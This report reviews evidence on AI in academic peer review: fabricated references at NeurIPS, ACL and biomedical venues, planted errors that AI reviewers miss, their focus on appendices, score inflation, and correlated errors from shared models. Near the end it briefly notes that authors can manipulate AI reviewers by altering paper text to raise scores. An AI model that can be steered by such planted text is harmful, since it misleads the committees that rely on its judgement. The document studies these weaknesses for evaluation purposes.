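The AI-detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found 100 fabricated references in 53 of them. Three to five reviewers had assessed each paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 66 of the references as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. One listed its authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe", and another still had the placeholder "Firstname Lastname". Others were harder to catch, such as a reference with a working link to a different paper.

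The number of papers with non-existent references grew quickly at three language-processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched 17,842 papers from these conferences and their workshops for references that did not match any known title, then checked the suspicious ones by hand. They found at least one non-existent reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, 3.7% of papers had one. The true number may be higher because they searched only for references to certain sources, but they also counted references that got at least two key details of a real paper wrong.

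Outside these AI conferences, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of a leading computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers. The share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

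Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method and got much higher numbers. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from three preprint servers and an archive of biomedical journals, and counted those they could not find anywhere. Some references always fail such a search, so the researchers used the rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the excess to language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in the biomedical journals. They estimate that there were 146,932 fabricated references across the four collections in all of 2025.

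The *Lancet* study found fabricated references in one paper in 277. Those papers had 1.4 each on average, and the study covered about 50 references per paper, which implies that about 0.01% of references were fabricated. The other biomedical estimate, by Zhao and colleagues, is roughly 25 times higher. Counting individual fabrications probably misses many, while counting the excess could include real references that have become hard to find. The evidence that fabricated references have increased is therefore stronger than the evidence for how many there are.

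Journal review removes few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that contained untraceable references, and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. This figure may be somewhat too high if it includes real references that the search missed, because an editor would have had no reason to remove those.

When a reference is fabricated, readers can't look up the source to check the claim, and the authors evidently didn't check it either. This doesn't mean that the results are wrong or prove that AI wrote the paper. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors may copy false entries from search engines or reference managers, and Ansari found one NeurIPS fabrication in an earlier preprint by other authors.

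Nobody has reported how many reviewers of these papers used AI, so this may be mainly a failure of ordinary peer review to catch a mistake that AI has made more common. Reviewers can hardly look up 40 references per paper. Software can, but a person still needs to confirm the results. In the conference study, 77% of papers with at least four suspicious references had a non-existent reference, but only 5% of papers with a single suspicious reference did.

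### Flaws that models overlook

AAAI's review system missed more than a third of the errors that researchers planted to test it. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. For *Beyond Imitation* (2026), researchers had a model insert contradictions into papers, and every review system they tested did worse on real mistakes than on the inserted ones. People who examined 50 of the insertions said that 34% did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences.

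Missing information seems especially hard for models to notice. All 11 systems that Litvak tested missed the same seven of the 100 planted errors, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statements about preregistration (publishing a plan before collecting data) and about reporting every measure. Without such statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only those that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but the test included no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many would.

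### Criticism from the appendix

AI reviewers also criticise different parts of a paper than human reviewers do. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, studied 2,000 conference papers, 800 of them from ACL, EMNLP, COLM and ICLR's latest rounds. They asked four current models from OpenAI and Anthropic to review papers in the conference's usual style, then had each model identify the section behind each weakness it had raised. For comparison, they had one of the models identify the sections behind the weaknesses raised in human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024, before AI help was common.

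| | Human reviews, ICLR 2021–2024 | AI reviews, ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses that draw on the appendix at all | 8.4% | 62.0% |
| Weaknesses that draw only on the appendix | 4.4% | 14.2% |

GPT-5, an older model, drew on the appendix for less than 30% of the weaknesses it listed. The newer models' criticism of appendices mostly concerned methods, results and analysis, while human reviewers complained much more about presentation, for instance when authors had put an essential explanation in the appendix.

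A few extra appendix pages can't plausibly explain a sevenfold difference, although the two groups of papers were not quite comparable. Papers in the AI group had appendices of at least 15 pages, and those in the human group at least 10. It is less clear that the models are wrong to do this. Most of the 62% also involved the main text, and finding a contradiction between a paper's main claim and a table in its appendix is useful. Ghosh and colleagues did not test whether the criticisms were correct, but they found that many concerned small technical details, and a long list of these could make a good paper look weak.

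Reviews posted under human reviewers' names have begun to follow the same pattern. The share of the weaknesses they listed that drew on the appendix rose from 6.1% at ICLR 2025 to 11.3% in 2026 and 27.6% in 2027. If people working alone still drew on the appendix for 8.4% of weaknesses and models did so for 62%, about 36% of the weaknesses in the 2027 reviews would have come from models. This estimate is rough because writing habits also change, and the timing alone does not prove that AI caused the increase.

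### Do AI-assisted reviews raise scores?

*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) estimated that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8% of the reviews at ICLR 2024. When an AI-assisted review and a human review of the same paper gave different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher in 53.4% of pairs. Among similar papers near the acceptance threshold, those with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted.

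That effect is large for one review but plausible for a borderline paper. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) found in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 and 2025 gave scores about a quarter of a point higher on a ten-point scale. If a paper has four reviews, one such review raises its average by about 0.06 points. Based on their estimate of how average scores relate to decisions, this would raise a paper's chance of acceptance from 50% to about 55%.

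The claim that AI help raises scores is plausible but unproven, because both studies are observational. Reviewers who use AI may be more generous anyway, or may know less about the topic and hesitate to give a low score. The two studies also share the ICLR 2024 data, so they are not independent. ICML's randomised test of its AI rules found almost no difference in scores, but it could have missed a small effect of AI use itself.

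#### Favouritism or generosity to weak papers?

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers. They analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They classed a text as AI-assisted if its word choice suggested that a model had produced over 15% of it.

AI-assisted reviews at ICLR gave higher scores than human reviews did, but showed no clear bias toward AI-assisted papers. When the researchers compared only reviews of the same paper, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.24 points higher and AI-assisted papers 0.34 points higher, and the difference between those gaps could easily be due to chance. Without that restriction, the gaps were 0.25 and 0.63 points, which made the reviews look biased.

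Most of the apparent favouritism toward AI-assisted papers came from generous scoring of weak papers. When another reviewer had scored a paper 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews scored it 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, but there was little difference for strong papers. AI-assisted papers benefited more often because they made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest.

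Some favouritism may remain, because an analysis of middling papers still found an extra advantage of about half a point for AI-assisted ones. The comparisons within the same paper did not confirm this, but they included only about 65 AI-assisted papers at each middling score, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

#### Scores from a model alone

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write complete reviews, without a human reviewer, for a random sample of ICLR 2025 submissions. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, whether people thought the paper was good or bad, so an area chair would learn almost nothing from its scores. The AI-assisted reviews from the conference itself separated weak papers from strong ones better than GPT-4o did, but not as well as human reviews did.

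The human reviewer therefore seems to restore some of the lost information. Reviewers might be correcting the model's score, but many may never have asked for one. Someone who decides on a score of 3 and has a model polish the text would still be counted as an AI-assisted reviewer in the data.

Models also vary. Fichtl and colleagues compared three of them with human reviewers on their 50 ICLR submissions.

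| Reviewer | Average score (1 to 10) | Accepted papers' lead over rejected ones | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 1.53 | – |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 | 7.9 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 | 7.9 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

GPT-5 scored the papers too high but ranked them in roughly the same order as people did. The other two models' scores barely separated accepted papers from rejected ones. This measure unfairly favors human reviewers because their scores helped decide which papers the conference accepted. All of these models have since been superseded, so a conference would need to test a current one before relying on or dismissing its scores.

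#### A simulated conference

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) used language models to both write and review papers. They took 100 human-written ICLR papers and had DeepSeek models write papers on the same topics. Another DeepSeek model then acted as three reviewers and an area chair, and papers with an average score of at least 6 counted as accepted.

Of the AI-written papers, 78% were accepted, compared with 49% of the human ones. Yet the experiments in the AI-written papers were never run, because the researchers saved time by having the model predict the results and write them up. A human reviewer might also miss this from the paper alone, but it shows that a high score from a model is not evidence that the experiments took place.

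The average scores differed only slightly, at 6.21 and 5.94, but they fell on either side of the acceptance cut-off, so the gap in acceptance makes the difference look larger than it was. People who compared 15 pairs of papers preferred the human-written one 56.7% of the time and the AI-written one 33.3% of the time. The researchers chose the pairs where the model's scores differed most, so the comparison tests its most extreme judgements and does not show how often it was wrong overall.

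The simulation also suggests that a model may score critical research too low. Human-written papers whose abstracts contained more negative words, as papers on bias or risk often do, tended to get lower scores. About 5% of the human papers remained below the cut-off after five rounds of revision, even though real ICLR reviewers had given them middling scores and one had been good enough for ICLR 2024.

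These results don't contradict the finding that real AI-assisted reviews show little favouritism, because the simulation compared papers written entirely by AI with human-written ones and had no human reviewer to moderate the scores.

### When several reviewers consult the same model

Reviewers who rely on the same model may all miss the same flaw. Suppose a person finds a serious flaw 30% of the time and a model finds it 60% of the time.

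| How four reviewers work | Chance that all four miss the flaw |
|---|---|
| Each reads the paper without AI | 24% (0.7⁴) |
| All repeat the same AI review | 40% |
| Each reads the paper and also uses the AI review | 10% (0.4 × 0.7⁴) |

The model is twice as good as any one person, but repeating its review is worse than having four people read the paper. Doing both works best, assuming that people's mistakes are independent of the model's and that seeing the AI review doesn't make people read less carefully.

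An area chair can't tell from the reviews which of these happened. If the AI review has a 60% chance of finding the flaw and all four reviewers repeat it, the chance that they all miss the flaw is 40%. An area chair who thought the four had judged the paper independently, each with the same 60% chance, would put it at 2.6% (0.4⁴). False criticisms can mislead in the same way. If the AI review wrongly lists a key comparison as missing, four reviewers may repeat the error and make it look like a consensus.

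Rerunning a model does not give an independent opinion. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on the same papers, and the extra runs found no additional planted errors. The best single model caught 71 errors, while the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together caught 91. But all 11 systems missed the same seven errors. If their mistakes had been independent, there would have been only about a 1.5% chance of even one error being missed by all of them.

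Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern in scores for 60 ICLR 2026 papers. AI reviewers' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.49) than with human reviewers' scores (0.15). The AI reviewers also used stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no comparable phrase appeared in the human reviews of even 1% of papers.

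The effect was much smaller in the conference's real reviews. Reviews of different papers averaged 0.486 on a measure of text similarity if a detector had labelled them fully AI-generated, and 0.467 otherwise. Reviewers use different models and prompts, and some of the labelled reviews may have contained a person's own points.

Still, reviewers' use of the same models could affect many papers. If the 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews that the detector labelled fully AI-generated were spread at random across papers, about one in five papers with four reviews would have had at least two of them.

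Area chairs may use a model as well. Sharma and colleagues found signs of substantial AI use in 49% of ICLR 2025 meta-reviews. Among papers with similar scores, those with an AI-assisted meta-review had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. When GPT-4o wrote meta-reviews by itself, it accepted only 19% of 230 papers, compared with the conference's 47%, so area chairs don't seem to have been following the model. Perhaps they more often ask for help after deciding to accept a paper.

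### Should conferences stop automating reviews?

Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not write paper reviews. They would accept AI for tasks whose results people can quickly check, such as finding non-existent references. They say that before a system influences acceptance decisions, it must resist manipulation and preserve the variety of opinions that human reviewers provide. Authors can sway an AI reviewer by changing a paper's text, and the researchers found that this raised scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

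The main reply to concerns about these errors is that human review is unreliable and overloaded. The NeurIPS experiments with two committees support the claim that it is unreliable. The evidence of overload is less direct. AAAI's submissions doubled in a year, but according to Biswas and colleagues its committee nearly tripled, so each member may not have had more work. The bigger problem may have been having to recruit less experienced members.

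Baumann and colleagues answer that human errors at least differ from one another, so they partly cancel out when a committee combines several reviews, while errors from a shared model do not. This argument is good for scores, where a harsh reviewer can offset a generous one, but weaker for flaws that nearly everyone overlooks. In the experiment where one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw, four reviewers with the same success rate would together have caught it only 5% of the time. Several people per paper also missed the fabricated references at NeurIPS.

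Both sides lack measurements they need. Baumann and colleagues measured similarity, agreement and manipulation, but not whether AI reviews lead to worse decisions. They found that average human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than average AI scores. But area chairs may have trusted the human reviews more, and an average of several human scores varies less than a single AI score.

AI reviews did well in AAAI's survey, and 61.5% of respondents expected such reviews to be useful in future. Neither result shows that the conference chose better papers. In a survey from ICLR 2025, 56% of reviewers opposed official AI-generated reviews.

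The case for stopping AI peer review is strongest when AI reviews replace human ones or are not labelled. AAAI's AI reviews avoid some of these problems because they are labelled and give no scores. But one system writes them all, so if it consistently misses a type of error, its reviews would miss that error across the whole conference.
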